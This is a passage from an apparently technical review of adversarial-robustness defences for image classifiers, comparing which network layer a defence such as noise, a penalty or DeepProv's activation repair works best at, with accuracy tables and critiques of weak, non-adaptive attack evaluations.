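The third layer, which the method had flagged, was the best choice all four times. Penalising the first layer helped only with TRADES.

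Noise worked better in early layers, whereas the penalty worked better in late ones. Noise trains the layers after it to tolerate a disturbance. A penalty at layer 3 changes the weights of layers 1 to 3, because all of them affect how far apart the clean and attacked activations are at that point. Adding noise early or a penalty late therefore trains more layers, which could explain both results even if no layer is especially fragile.

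On CIFAR-10, Khalooei and colleagues penalised only the second learnable layer, in a VGG-19 and a wide residual network. Under FGSM with a limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, accuracy rose from 72.21% to 73.35% in the VGG-19 and from 47.11% to 48.17% in the residual network. Clean accuracy fell by 0.13 points in the VGG-19 and 0.79 points in the residual network. The paper's headline improvements of 8.52% and 7.55% are the summed changes in accuracy on clean images and at four attack sizes, so the average gains are 1.7 and 1.5 points.

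Even these gains are uncertain, because the attack was weak. At a limit of 0.2, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to a fifth of the full range, FGSM still left the penalised residual network with 42.65% accuracy. A strong attack of that size would probably bring accuracy close to zero. The choice of layer is also unclear, since the paper names the first layer of the VGG-19 as the most vulnerable in one passage and the second in another.

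### Repairing one layer at a time

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of positions in a residual network. Its method corrects activations without changing any weights. It first records which units (whole channels, in convolutional layers) are active on clean and attacked inputs, and how strongly. A second network then learns to distinguish the two sets of recordings, which helps identify the units that matter most. The repair switches off units active only under attack and moves the activations of other selected units toward values typical of clean inputs.

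Two of the five networks in the study are convolutional, a plain network and a ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10. The other three are fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits or detect malware. The table gives the ResNet-18's percentage accuracy under attack after repairs at a single position. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and the SIT attack transforms blocks of the image to find perturbations that also work on other networks.

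| Position of the repair | FGSM | PGD | APGD | SPSA | Square | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08 | 7.15 | 2.95 | 24.03 | 4.14 | 0.79 |
| Stem, convolution | 14.30 | 11.10 | 3.38 | 33.90 | 21.45 | 11.80 |
| Stem, normalisation and ReLU | 21.04 | 21.00 | 3.33 | 40.07 | 26.34 | 10.71 |
| Stage 1 | 35.22 | 13.04 | 16.88 | 33.11 | 25.85 | 13.31 |
| Stage 2 | 45.34 | 60.73 | 25.07 | 35.78 | 36.06 | 9.99 |
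| Stage 3 | 58.19 | 46.21 | 3.47 | 31.34 | 20.85 | 9.99 |
| Stage 4 | 11.72 | 7.59 | 3.33 | 25.69 | 28.13 | 9.99 |
| Average pooling | 11.60 | 7.49 | 3.49 | 25.30 | 8.70 | 9.99 |
| All positions | 64.72 | 63.29 | 26.29 | 44.18 | 37.57 | 17.65 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that repairing early layers is most effective, but this fits their fully connected networks better than the ResNet-18. In one of the malware detectors, repairing the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0.05% to 77.16%. In the ResNet-18, repairs to stage 2 or 3 worked best against four of the six attacks. Repairing the stem's convolution helped little against FGSM, PGD and APGD, and repairs after stage 3 hardly helped against them.

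The differences between positions may be partly accidental. In the plain convolutional network, repairs at a max pooling layer gave 16.91% under FGSM, while repairs at the dropout layer directly after it gave 30.08%. Dropout randomly removes activations during training but normally does nothing once training ends, so both layers should have had the same activations to repair. If so, the search for repairs alone can cause a difference of 13 points.

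The accuracies are also not comparable with those of a network under direct attack, because Ben Hmida and colleagues report no attack adapted to the repaired network. They measure accuracy on attacked inputs before and after the correction. The repairs seem to depend closely on the attack used to choose them. When Square was used to choose repairs at all positions of the ResNet-18, accuracy under FGSM was 11.32%, practically the same as without repairs.

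The repairs lowered clean accuracy from 87.94% to between 84% and 86%. To preserve accuracy on clean inputs, Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector to the ResNet-18 and repaired only the inputs it flagged. An attacker who could also fool the detector would avoid the repairs.

### A useful place to act isn't necessarily the source

Only experiments that keep the method fixed and move it between layers can show whether position matters.

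| Study | Network | What moves between layers | Best position | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | VGG-16 | noise during training on clean images | early convolutions | FGSM |
| Kumari and colleagues | wide residual network | perturbation during adversarial fine-tuning | deep, but not the last layers | PGD |
| Khalooei and colleagues | three hidden layers, toy data | penalty on the perturbation-to-signal ratio | third hidden layer | FGSM |
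| Ben Hmida and colleagues | ResNet-18 | correction of activations | mostly stages 2 and 3 | six attacks, none adapted to the repairs |

The position of a defence clearly affects the results, but the best position depends on the method. None of these comparisons used the full AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, so even the rankings within each study could change under a stronger attack. Suresh and colleagues tested their new stem with AutoAttack, but at only one position. Networks with bounded layers have guarantees that no attack can break, but they constrain every layer at once.

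A fair test could place Suresh and colleagues' filter before each stage of a ResNet-20 in turn. The filter's strength would have to be adjusted at each position to keep clean accuracy equal, since a filter that erases more of the image will usually block more of the attack too. The test would only identify the best place for that filter.

The stage at which a defence acts does not reveal where the weakness originates. The guided denoiser for Inception v3, for example, acts on the pixels, but it works by removing perturbations that later layers would amplify.

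The stem is a similar case. Suresh and colleagues made naturally trained networks more robust by changing little besides the stem, yet Bakiskan and colleagues' network lost hardly any robustness with a naturally trained stem, as long as the later layers were trained adversarially. A filter at the stem can thus protect the layers after it, but adversarial training can also make those layers robust without one.
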